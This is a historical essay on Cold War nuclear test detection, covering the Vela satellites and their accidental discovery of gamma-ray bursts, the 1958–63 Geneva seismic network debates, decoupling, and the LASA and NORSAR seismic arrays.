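On 16 October 1963, six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect, an Atlas-Agena rocket launched the first two Vela satellites. Each fired its own motor to enter a circular orbit about 112,000 kilometres up, on the opposite side of the Earth from the other. One orbit took more than four days. From that height, each satellite had a view of nearly half the Earth's surface and nearly the whole sky. The Earth blocked a patch of sky only about six degrees wide, which was visible from the other satellite. The orbit also lay outside most of the Van Allen belts, zones of trapped particles that would have swamped the detectors.

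Each satellite was a twenty-sided solid about five feet tall and weighed a little over 400 pounds, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). Solar cells covered nineteen faces, and the rocket motor's exhaust took up the twentieth. Each of the twelve corners had an X-ray detector, and eighteen more detectors inside the satellite measured gamma rays and neutrons.

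X-rays carry most of the energy of a bomb that explodes in space, so the X-ray detectors would have the strongest signal. But charged particles and X-rays from the Sun, and cosmic particles from much farther away, can cause a false alarm in any one detector. The designers therefore wanted a simultaneous signal from the gamma-ray detectors, and then neutrons as further confirmation. Bonnell and Klebesadel explain this reasoning in *A Brief History of the Discovery of Cosmic Gamma-Ray Bursts* (1996). Ray Klebesadel had taken charge of the X-ray and gamma-ray instruments at Los Alamos in 1965. Panofsky's group had similarly advised in 1959 against identifying an explosion by its thermal radiation alone.

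The designers also had to plan for cheating. A tester could hide the first flash of X-rays by putting a thick shield between the bomb and the satellites or by exploding the bomb behind the Moon. But the bomb's radioactive cloud would still expand quickly, and no shield could cover all of it. The designers therefore also had the gamma-ray circuits record how the radiation changed over several seconds, to detect the delayed signal from the cloud.

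The first satellites sent data continuously for a few weeks and then on a schedule, with extra transmissions on request. In six months the ground stations received more than two billion bits, or about 250 megabytes. Eckhardt says in the 1982 article *The Weapons-Test Connection* that the ground stations could monitor the first four satellites only part of the time and so received only a fraction of the possible data. Later detectors stored a record only when the radiation rose sharply, because their memory could not hold everything between transmissions.

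### Six months that became years

ARPA had planned an experiment to find out whether satellites could detect explosions in space. Rockets often failed at the time, so early plans called for nine launches between June 1962 and July 1964 at a cost of $104 million, according to a history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s. By mid-1961 the plan was for ten satellites on five rockets, at a cost of $67 million. The estimate rose to about $80 million before the first launch.

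TRW, the company that built the satellites, designed the first ones to last six months, but the least successful of the first six lasted about five years. The first pair was enough to establish feasibility, so ARPA spread out the remaining launches and gave the later satellites more to do. The sixth and last launch was on 8 April 1970. The programme had cost an estimated $155 million when ARPA handed it to the Air Force in 1970 or early 1971, or about $13 million for each of the twelve satellites, unadjusted for inflation.

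Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, credited the contract for much of this. TRW had given up its usual fixed fee for one that depended on results, including how long the satellites worked in orbit, and called the contract the first of its kind. McNamara told President Johnson in July 1964 that the first pair's long life had saved $26 million and earned TRW $115,000 in extra fees. A bonus of that size probably explains little of the satellites' long life. The ARPA history gives a more convincing reason, that the government said clearly what it wanted and let the company decide how to build it. A joint technical group from the Air Force and the laboratories set the requirements, and TRW reported very few contract changes afterwards.

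The satellites may also have been useful before they flew. Robert Sproull, who became ARPA's director in 1963, later argued that the Limited Test Ban Treaty would not have gone through without the agency's work. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff could tell Congress that the treaty was safe because they believed ARPA's description of what its satellites would do, and that people would not have believed the same claims from the arms control agency. Sproull was praising his own agency, and he gave no evidence beyond his recollection. But the United States did make effective surveillance of foreign nuclear explosions a condition of ratifying the treaty, and the Senate consented to it in September 1963, before any Vela satellite had been launched.

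### The double flash

The first three pairs of satellites monitored only space, but the later ones, which the Air Force started launching in April 1967, also monitored the Earth. They were larger, at about 730 pounds. The earlier satellites had spun to stay steady, but these used motor-driven internal wheels to hold their position, so some of their instruments could face the Earth. Sandia added detectors for the radio pulse of a nuclear explosion, as well as bhangmeters, optical sensors that engineers had developed during American atmospheric tests. A bhangmeter records how bright the light is from one fraction of a millisecond to the next, without taking a picture.

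*Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch 1979) uses a 19-kiloton test in Nevada in 1952 to explain why an explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash. Within a millionth of a second, the remains of the bomb reach about ten million degrees. The air within a few metres absorbs the X-rays and reaches about a million degrees. A shock wave forms around this fireball and spreads outward, glowing intensely and hiding the fireball because it is opaque.

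As the shock grows, it has a larger glowing surface, but it also sweeps up cold air and cools. At first the growth has the larger effect, so the light brightens. In the Nevada test, cooling began to outweigh growth after about 0.3 milliseconds, and the light faded until about 12 milliseconds after the explosion. By then the fireball was 200 metres across and the shock had cooled enough to become transparent. Light from the much hotter interior began to escape, and the fireball brightened again until about 130 milliseconds, after which the interior cooled too.

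The second peak lasted about a hundred times as long as the first and contained about 99 percent of the light. The bomb's construction has no significant effect on this pattern because the fireball is mostly air by the time the peaks appear. A larger explosion takes longer to reach the minimum and the second peak, so analysts can estimate the yield from either time. The time of the minimum gives the better estimate.

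Lightning is the obvious possible source of false alarms. Barasch calculates that a one-kiloton explosion radiates about 10¹² joules in half a second and peaks at about 4 × 10¹² watts, more than ten times the generating capacity of the United States at the time. He compares this with a hypothetical case in which an ordinary lightning stroke is followed by an unusually bright and long one, which nobody had observed. Even that would peak at about 10¹⁰ watts, 1/400 of the explosion's peak. He concludes that the signature of a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

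The argument holds for distant sources of light on the ground or in the air. But a bhangmeter measures only the light that reaches it, so a small bright object close to the satellite could look like a large explosion far away. On 22 September 1979, two months before Barasch's paper came out, a ten-year-old Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, who had directed ARPA in the early 1960s, concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. Other government analysts thought it was, and no other sensor gave a result that both sides accepted.

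The bhangmeters had real explosions to detect because France and China had not joined the 1963 treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere. Conner reports that the satellites detected many foreign atmospheric tests. No country has announced a nuclear explosion in space since 1962, so the evidence that the satellites' detectors for such explosions would have worked comes from calculation, laboratory tests and the detectors' response to natural radiation.

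### Learning what else is up there

At the test-ban talks in 1959, the physicist Stirling Colgate asked the delegates whether gamma rays from a supernova, an exploding star, would set off the proposed satellites, and nobody knew. Los Alamos later searched the early Vela records around the times of known supernovae and found nothing.

Better detectors on the satellites launched in 1965 and 1967 made the question more pressing because they produced so many false alarms. Between May 1967 and August 1968, one satellite of the fourth pair recorded 73 events and its twin about 100, but only eight events reached both within ten seconds of each other. Seven of the eight were barely above the normal background, and five of those coincided with solar flares. The eighth, on 2 July 1967, was about a hundred times stronger than the background. Both satellites recorded it with the same double-peaked shape,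 and the older third pair also detected it.

Klebesadel kept files of events that had triggered the detectors but clearly did not come from a bomb. In 1969, he and his colleague Roy Olson found the strong event while reviewing old data. It did not look like a nuclear explosion, but they could not say what it was. They worried that cosmic rays or the Sun might have caused it, and in June 1970 they decided that a single event did not justify a paper.

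The satellites launched in 1969 and 1970 could also show where a signal came from. Light takes roughly a second to cross the orbit from one satellite to the other, and these satellites timed the start of an event to about a fifth of a second. The delay between them gives the direction:

cos(angle) = speed of light × delay ÷ distance between the satellites

The difference in a signal's arrival time at two satellites gave the angle between its source and the line joining them. If the satellites were 250,000 kilometres apart and the signal reached one of them half a second before the other, the source lay about 53 degrees off that line. The angle was uncertain by about ten degrees, and one pair could narrow the source only to a ring on the sky. Several pairs together narrowed it to one or two possible directions.

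This was enough to rule out the Sun and the Earth as sources. In 1973 Klebesadel, Olson and Ian Strong reported 16 gamma-ray bursts from beyond the solar system, found in data from July 1969 to July 1972. Instruments on a NASA satellite soon confirmed the discovery. Astronomers now link the bursts to the birth of black holes (Grant, 2020, *The mystery flash that changed astrophysics*).

Some astrophysicists suspected that secrecy had delayed the announcement, and Grant describes the data as declassified. Bonnell and Klebesadel say that neither the data nor the discovery was ever classified, and that the four years after 1969 were spent mostly on verifying the discovery. Their account fits the technical history better. The satellites launched in 1969 had an electronic fault that produced many spurious events, and Klebesadel and Olson had to write software to sort through them.

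The search near known supernovae had failed because it could find only what the scientists already had in mind. The group found the bursts when it listed every signal that crossed the threshold, compared satellites and only then looked for causes. Such a list takes years of routine operation to build and cannot be hurried in a crisis. For the network's main job, Los Alamos needed only to be sure that the bursts were not bombs, and the detector data were enough to establish that long before anyone could explain them.

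NASA also used the satellites to warn of solar flares during crewed flights, and the Air Force's weather service used them to forecast conditions in space. By 1977 Los Alamos scientists had published about 400 journal articles from their work on nuclear tests and natural radiation in space. Sandia engineers invented a way of levelling solder with hot air for Vela's circuits. Circuit board makers adopted it, and a 1989 estimate, repeated in Sandia Lab News, put their savings at about $250 million a year.

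### The hand-over

In August 1977 the four newest satellites were still working after more than seven years, though some of their instruments had deteriorated. The Air Force was already putting nuclear detectors on its Defense Support Program satellites, which watch for the heat of missile launches, and it later put them on Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. The military needed both systems anyway, so it no longer had to launch satellites mainly to look for nuclear tests. The Air Force switched off the last Vela on 27 September 1984, more than fifteen years after its launch.

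## Seismic stations and arrays, 1958 to 1985

Aircraft filters could detect a nuclear test in the air, and the Vela satellites later monitored space for tests, but neither could record much from an explosion deep underground. From 1958 to 1963, diplomats trying to ban all nuclear tests therefore spent much of their time arguing about seismometers and a proposed worldwide network that was never built.

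### A network designed from one explosion

On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. It was the first nuclear test whose radioactive products all stayed in the rock. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismometers had detected the explosion only up to 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. But that record contains many other signals of about the same size within a single day, so someone who did not already know when to look could hardly have picked out the explosion.

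Rainier was still the only underground nuclear explosion on record when the Conference of Experts met in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries had seven weeks to work out how to police a test ban. Seismology was then a small field, with records that were mostly on paper and that few people saw outside the institutions that owned them.

The experts had only one accepted way of telling an earthquake from an explosion, which was to check whether the ground first rose or dropped when the P-wave arrived. The P-wave is the fastest seismic wave, a compressional wave that travels through the deep interior of the Earth. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so its P-wave should first lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake the rock moves towards some stations and away from others, so the ground should first drop at some of them. If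 one station recorded a drop, the event was an earthquake. The Western delegates wanted at least five well-placed stations to get a clear reading of this first motion.

The method could show that an event was an earthquake but could not prove that it was a bomb. When the experts wrote of identifying 90 percent of events, they meant showing that 90 percent of the earthquakes of a given size were earthquakes. The other 10 percent would remain possible bombs.

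| Plan | Posts on land | What the planners expected |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Spacing suited to hearing tests in the air; existing earthquake stations would cover tests underground |
| American study | About 650 | 90 percent identified at one kiloton and above |
| British, which the conference adopted | 160 to 170, plus about ten ships | 90 percent identified at five kilotons and above |

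Western delegates would not rely on the existing stations in the Soviet Union, because swapping a few wires in a seismometer could turn an upward first motion into a downward one and make a bomb look like an earthquake. The Soviet delegation considered 650 posts unacceptable. William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of about ten seismometers per post. According to Scoville, the Soviet side had pressed for a network reliable down to one kiloton, which he took as a sign that they did not intend to cheat.

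The plan would have put 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union. The network would have needed roughly 5,000 specialists worldwide, about 30 per post, plus supporting staff. The talks seem to have produced no reliable cost estimate. In May 1960 a study for the Defense Department put the cost of installing 21 posts in the Soviet Union at $1 billion to $5 billion, but this included large airfields and the hire of icebreakers. Officials declared the study invalid a few weeks later.

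The conference did not settle who would decide when to inspect a suspicious site. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### Two lines through the same data

In October 1958, shortly before formal negotiations opened, the United States held another test series, Hardtack II, in Nevada. The underground explosions Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (about 20 kilotons) produced seismic records good enough to check the Geneva estimates. The results were discouraging, as American seismologists concluded that Rainier's magnitude had been closer to 4.06 than 4.25. The seven best stations had given unusually high readings.

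If bombs produce weaker seismic signals than expected, more earthquakes will match the signal from a bomb of a given size. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet side that the Geneva network would identify 90 percent of events only at about 20 kilotons and above, rather than at five and above. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the U.S. Air Force, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, whereas the Geneva experts had expected 20 to 100. He placed 100 to 500 of these earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China, where, according to Richards and Zavales, the true number was about zero.

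Soviet and American scientists argued over the new data in Geneva in November and December 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the meetings from the verbatim records. The Soviet scientists objected that the American seismometers did not match the 1958 specification and that the Americans had used the wrong magnitude scale. The Soviet scientists also left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions. At about that distance, a layer in the upper mantle spreads the waves out and weakens them. The Americans kept all the stations, which lowered the average magnitude.

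The two sides drew different lines through much the same data. For a one-kiloton explosion, the American line gave magnitude 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year exceed a one-kiloton explosion in magnitude, and the Soviets concluded that 3,000 do. Every scientist sided with his own government, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to emphasise disagreement.

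Seismologists later had hundreds of tests to work with. In the table, m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Source of the formula | Formula | Magnitude of one kiloton | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959 | m = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y | 3.65 | 13 kt |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | m = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y | 4.20 | 7 kt |
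| Nevada, wet volcanic rock (published 1981) | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y | 3.92 | 11 kt |
| Main Soviet site in Kazakhstan (published 1992) | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y | 4.45 | 2.5 kt |

The later figure for the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada is almost exactly halfway between the two sides' estimates. But the dispute was about detecting explosions in the Soviet Union, where the American estimate was much too pessimistic. A one-kiloton explosion at the Kazakhstan site has the same magnitude as one of about 4.5 kilotons in Nevada, because the rock around the bomb transmits more of its energy and the waves lose less on their way to distant stations.

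There were early hints that underground explosions in some other places produced stronger seismic signals than explosions of the same size in Nevada. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported a signal as strong as that of a five-kiloton bomb in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, did not believe the report because it gave no confirming details. In December 1961 the United States exploded three kilotons in a New Mexico salt bed in the Gnome test. The Americans had expected salt to weaken the signal, but it was clearly larger than the signal from Logan, a five-kiloton test in Nevada, and stations in Japan and Sweden detected it.

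American scientists found that an explosion in loose sand and gravel gives a seismic signal one-seventh as large as the same explosion in volcanic rock and one-fourteenth as large as in granite, which lowers the magnitude by about 0.8 and 1.1. A tester who tried to hide an explosion this way would probably leave a visible crater, since loose ground tends to collapse into the space left by the bomb.

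The uncertainty affected the negotiations. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which it took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the limit in March, on condition that both sides also suspended smaller tests. If they had signed, the limit would have allowed tests of up to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

### The big hole

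Early in 1959 the Americans introduced a second difficulty. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, scientists at RAND had worked out the theory of decoupling. A bomb that goes off in a tight hole crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, so the pressure is low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300, so that a 300-kiloton bomb could look like a one-kiloton bomb.

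Latter presented the theory in Geneva together with Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban. The Soviet scientists first argued that a cavity would make no difference, or would even strengthen the signal. According to Barth, they kept rejecting the theory as speculation. Richards and Zavales write that after several meetings they accepted the physics but saw no proof that anyone could make the method work. The Soviet scientists also asked why a government that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to break it.

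A monitoring network has to account for people who try to hide from it, and a country could muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. No one has measured a reduction larger than a factor of about 70. Building a cavity also proved harder than calculating its effect. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a 100-ton explosion and expected it to take a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, even though they did not need to keep the work secret.

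### The Berkner panel

James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, asked a group under Lloyd Berkner to find ways to improve the Geneva network without adding manned posts. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), whose members included Bethe and Romney, met for two days in January. It did not address decoupling then, but in a later report that March it estimated that a tester could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock.

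The panel thought four improvements were within reach. Seismologists could study the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which by a conservative estimate would let them identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. They could put seismometers in holes thousands of feet deep, away from surface noise. They could install 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Or they could fill the gaps between posts in earthquake zones with unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart.

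The panel estimated that each post would need 35 of these unmanned stations, with instruments costing $10,000 to $30,000 per station. Twenty posts would therefore need 700 stations and up to $21 million in instruments, not counting the cost of building roads to them. Someone would have to visit the stations every 30 to 60 days, and the host country might tamper with them. According to Richards and Zavales, the March report expected the stations to identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events.

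The panel's lasting effect was on research. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year from the government, and the panel proposed about $18 million. The government largely followed this advice through the underground branch of Project Vela. Part of the money paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, about 125 stations with identical instruments, most of them outside the United States. The network's earthquake records became important evidence for the theory of plate tectonics.

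The first stations were running by 11 October 1961, when the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test, in Kazakhstan. Six of them recorded it, as did a Swedish station, and analysts apparently recognised it as nuclear. But when the Atomic Energy Commission announced a later and larger test at the same site in February 1962, it was widely reported as the first. Supporters of a ban pointed to how quickly the United States had identified the February test. Few, if any, knew that seismologists had already recorded the October one.

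### A thousand tremors a year

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1962) gives the figures that American and British experts agreed on in Washington in March 1962. They expected the Geneva network to detect events down to magnitude 3.75, or about 1,000 shallow tremors a year in the Soviet Union. Stations outside the country could detect about 125 a year, at magnitude 4.75 or slightly less. Nearly all of these would be earthquakes.

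Suppose that seismologists can clear 99 percent of the earthquakes and wrongly leave 1 percent under suspicion. This seems like a very good result, but 1 percent of 1,000 is ten earthquakes a year. If the Soviet Union also carries out one secret test and the network flags it, there are eleven suspects, and

share of suspects that are tests = tests ÷ (tests + earthquakes × error rate) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent

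Ten of every eleven accusations would be false, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to tell which ones. In the winter of 1962 to 1963, Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union and Khrushchev offered two or three. The figures in the table are for inspectors who choose among the suspected tests at random.

| Earthquakes a year | Error rate | Suspects, with one real test | Chance that 3 inspections include the test | Chance that 10 do |
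|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (magnitude 3.75) | 1 percent | 11 | 27 percent | 91 percent |
| 1,000 (magnitude 3.75) | 10 percent | 101 | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| 125 (magnitude 4.75) | 10 percent | 13 or 14 | 22 percent | 74 percent |

A more sensitive network therefore needs a lower error rate, or it uses up the inspections on earthquakes. Small quotas might still have deterred a government that needed a series of tests. If inspectors had a 27 percent chance of visiting the site of each test, a country that tested once a year for five years would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one such visit. Even at the right site, inspectors would have had to prove a violation by searching for recent shafts and tunnels, and might have had to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

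The actual error rate in 1962 was far above 1 percent. The experts in Washington agreed that Western stations could identify shallow Soviet earthquakes only if they were large. But earlier estimates of the number of earthquakes, extrapolated from records for 1932 and 1936, turned out to be too high. By July, newer data had reduced the estimate from 100 a year to about 40 at magnitude 4.75 and above, and from 600 to 170 at magnitude 4 and above. American officials then expected 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year at magnitude 4.75 or more, which was a quarter to three-eighths of the total and not far above the eight to ten inspections that Kennedy requested.

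The Gnome explosion showed how inspection rules could fail. The Soviet Union had proposed allowing inspections only if stations narrowed an event down to an area of 200 square kilometres and it was no more than 60 kilometres deep. When seismologists located Gnome from its signals, the true site was outside the permitted area, and they estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres when the bomb had been only about 350 metres deep. Under those rules, a known nuclear explosion would have counted as an earthquake. The errors arose because seismic waves travel at different speeds in different regions of the crust. Seismologists could correct for this only where they had already recorded events of known position.

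The two sides came closest to agreement on unmanned stations. After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet Union offered to accept sealed automatic seismometers, nicknamed black boxes, on its territory. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviets would agree to only three. The Soviets also wanted the stations to replace inspections, while the Americans wanted both.

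### How an array works

A seismic array is a group of seismometers whose records an analyst combines into one. A wave from a distant explosion crosses the array at a known speed, so it reaches some instruments earlier than others. The analyst shifts each record in time to cancel the delay and adds them together. If there are N instruments, the signal becomes N times as large because every copy lines up. Random noise is sometimes up and sometimes down, and it partly cancels, so it grows only by the square root of N. The signal therefore stands out better by a factor of

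N ÷ √N = √N

Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each unit represents a tenfold increase in signal size. An array of 100 ideal instruments would improve the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold and so detect events one magnitude unit smaller than a single instrument can. Analysts can also aim the array at one region of the Earth by choosing delays that line up waves from that direction but not from others. A computer can aim it at many regions in turn using the same records.

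Going from 10 instruments to 100 would ideally improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The Panel on Seismic Improvement expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude instead of 0.5. Its general estimate for k times as many instruments was k^0.2 to k^0.4, instead of k^0.5. The panel expected less than the ideal because it planned to put all 100 instruments in the same square, three kilometres on a side. Instruments close together record some of the same noise, and this shared noise adds up just as the signal does. The panel did not yet know how far apart the instruments had to be to avoid this, and wanted measurements at spacings of 150 to 1,500 feet.

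### Montana

After building five small arrays in the United States, ARPA built a much larger one in Montana, called LASA. Paul Green, who worked on the project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, described its design in *A Large Aperture Seismic Array* (1965). The design had 525 seismometers in holes 200 feet deep, spread over an area 200 kilometres across. They were arranged in 21 groups of 25, each about as large as one of the earlier arrays. The planners had no time to survey several sites properly, so they chose the country around Miles City, which was quiet and had a simple crust.

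Green explained that the main purpose was to get a clearer view of events that seismologists could already detect, rather than to find much smaller ones. A large array can also separate waves that come from slightly different directions. Noise with a five-second period has a wavelength of about 16 kilometres, so the instruments must be far apart to record it differently.

Each instrument in the array sent 20 readings a second over telephone lines and microwave links to a centre in Billings. At 14 bits a reading, the array produced as much data in under four hours as the first two Vela satellites sent in six months. Computers at the centre recorded the readings on magnetic tape, searched them for events, and erased the tape if they found nothing of interest.

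If the noise at every instrument were independent, 525 of them would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 23, or nearly 1.4 units of magnitude. *Interim Report on Capabilities of the Experimental Large Aperture Seismic Array* (Briscoe, Capon and colleagues, 1966) gives the gain measured after a few months of operation. When the records were carefully aligned afterwards, 475 instruments gave a factor of about 13, against an ideal of 22. The automatic system in Billings gave only about 4.5, measured on three events. Part of the shortfall came from the rock under some stations, which made waves arrive up to 0.6 seconds early or late. The useful waves have a period of around one second, so an error of half a second makes records cancel instead of add.

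A single seismometer at the site could detect half of all events at magnitude 4.1. Subtracting the automatic gain suggests a threshold of about 3.5, and careful processing might have lowered it to about 3.0. Briscoe and colleagues had not yet checked these figures directly. The automatic system gave a few false alarms a day.

The array's most thorough processing, which went beyond detection, took 20 hours of computer time for one event. A single array, even a very large one, also locates events poorly. The team expected to place them to within about two degrees, or roughly 220 kilometres, which is too imprecise for sending inspectors, so a network of widely separated stations was still necessary.

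The early results also showed why the 1958 method had been so weak. An explosion should first push the ground up at every instrument. For one known explosion, the ground appeared to move up first on only 10 percent of the raw records and down on 40 percent, and the rest were unclear. After processing, 70 percent showed upward motion, but 20 percent still showed downward motion, so a seismologist applying the Geneva rule would have classified the explosion as an earthquake.

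### Norway

The planners of LASA assumed that a few such arrays could monitor the whole world. Norway was a good place for the second because its geology was well suited to recording Soviet explosions. In June 1968 the Norwegian and US governments signed an agreement that allowed anyone to use the data. The Norwegian defence research establishment built the array, and NORSAR, then a new institute, took it over on 1 July 1970. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, three scientists who worked there, gives its history.

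The NORSAR array had 132 short-period seismometers, in 22 groups of six, spread across 110 kilometres of south-eastern Norway. Each group also had a long-period seismometer. Because an array's signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of instruments, having a quarter as many as LASA, the earlier array in Montana, should raise the smallest detectable magnitude by only about 0.3. The builders needed agreements with 750 landowners and had to bury hundreds of kilometres of cable. About 100 IBM employees worked on the array's software in Washington from 1968 to 1970.

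The Americans paid the Norwegian builders 41 million kroner, about 400 million in today's money, mostly for roads, trenches, cables and vaults. The United States supplied the seismometers and computers separately. The wider programme's cost depends on what is counted. Ringdal and colleagues put spending on the underground branch of Vela at about $450 million by 1970. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives $202 million for seismology before 1970, including LASA, NORSAR and the worldwide network. The larger figure may include items such as test explosions and research on inspections.

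On 1 April 1976 ARPA told the Norwegians that it planned to reduce the array because it now preferred a worldwide set of single stations to a few giant arrays. Money may have mattered as well. ARPA's budget for seismic research had fallen from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975, without adjusting for inflation. It was $12 million in the year of the cut and $8 million by 1979. The array had worked, and test-ban talks had produced no breakthrough that might have made ARPA want to keep it at full size.

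The cut led NORSAR's staff to look for a smaller array. With American colleagues they designed NORESS, which opened in June 1985. Arrays of this type are usually no more than five kilometres across. NORESS recorded higher frequencies than the large arrays did, from events up to about 3,000 kilometres away. Noise at those frequencies has short wavelengths, about 600 metres at five vibrations a second by Green's figures, so instruments a few hundred metres apart can record nearly independent noise. A small array can therefore get close to the ideal gain without having to deal with 750 landowners.

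NORESS became the model for arrays in Finland, Germany and northern Norway. ARPA's seismic research budget that year was $14 million, so a network of such arrays was a much smaller project than another LASA. Delegates from the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose Group of Scientific Experts was working on a system for exchanging seismic data, visited NORSAR the week it opened.

Small arrays work best at short range. The Soviet Union was too large for arrays outside its borders to cover at regional distances, so they would have to be inside it, like the posts proposed in 1958.

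### Telling earthquakes from explosions

In the 1960s, seismologists found a better test than first motion for telling explosions from earthquakes, which was to compare two kinds of wave from the same event. P-waves typically vibrate between once every two seconds and five times a second. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and take about 20 seconds for each vibration. An underground explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with P-waves of similar size, partly because a fault slips over a larger area and for longer than an explosion lasts.

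In 1963 a group at Columbia University's geological observatory compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. For short-period waves of the same size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from any explosion. Others turned this into a routine comparison of two magnitudes, one from the P-waves and one from the surface waves. An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same P-wave magnitude would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1.

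Data from Nevada, which seismologists analysed in 1971 but did not release until several years later, showed that comparing surface waves with P-waves could distinguish explosions from earthquakes below magnitude 4. On average, the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large as those of explosions with equal P-waves, and the two groups remained distinct as events became smaller. However, a small explosion's surface waves disappear into the background noise, so analysts may have nothing to compare.

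In 1983 seismologists reported that depth or location alone was enough to rule out a nuclear test for 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 and above, and that comparing magnitudes could identify all the rest.

### Whether a ban could have been monitored

Richards and Zavales argue that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, and that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have done about ten times better than that demand.

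The first claim is sound if the standard was the magnitude 4.75 that the Americans had proposed in 1960. The worldwide stations could support the surface-wave test down to magnitude 4.5, although Richards and Zavales concede that the network would have needed more stations to improve detection in Europe and Asia. But the United States had dropped the 4.75 limit in 1962, and elsewhere in the paper Richards and Zavales give the desired capability as magnitude 4. The stations of the late 1960s could not identify events that small everywhere.

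The claim looks better when magnitude is converted to yield. By the later formula for the Kazakhstan site, magnitude 4.5 corresponds to a little over one kiloton, so an ordinary Soviet test there would have been hard to hide. But a country trying to cheat could have tested elsewhere. In Nevada rock the same magnitude corresponds to about five kilotons, and in loose gravel or a large cavity the yield could be much higher.

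Much of the evidence was published between 1971 and 1983, so a presidential adviser in 1968 could not have known all of it. Richards and Zavales write that the successful method came too late for the negotiations of 1958 to 1963. This is true of the finished method, but the Berkner panel had already pointed to surface waves in January 1959 and suggested that they might do much better than its cautious figure of 25 percent.

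For the second claim, they compare the Geneva plan with the International Monitoring System, whose 50 primary seismic stations can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. They estimate that the Geneva network, with 170 arrays, would reach about magnitude 3. The comparison is convincing about geography, since more stations closer to the events must help, but less convincing about what the network could have done in its own time. The modern stations have digital instruments and fast computers. In 1966 the best-equipped array in the world, when run automatically, achieved only about a third of the gain it got from careful off-line processing. The Geneva network would have reached magnitude 3 only if someone had kept upgrading it.

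Even so, most of the errors made monitoring look harder than it was. American witnesses told Congress that earthquakes were more common, signals weaker and detection thresholds higher than they really were. An operating network would have corrected these mistakes within a few years by counting the earthquakes.

In July 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban all others. Doubts about monitoring were an important reason but not the only one. The Soviet Union regarded inspections as a cover for espionage. Kennedy wanted more than the two-thirds Senate majority he needed, and doubted that a comprehensive ban could get even that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty only if the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests.

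Later events suggest that better seismology would not have been enough. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about 30 times the yield of the five-kiloton Nevada explosion that seismologists could by then tell from an earthquake. Checking a yield limit is harder than detecting a test, but that does not explain so high a limit; both governments wanted to keep testing.

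In the three decades after 1963, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, or about one a week. Seismologists learned to detect, identify and measure explosions from recordings of these tests, the kind of data the experts of 1958 had needed.

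## How the International Monitoring System was designed and how it works

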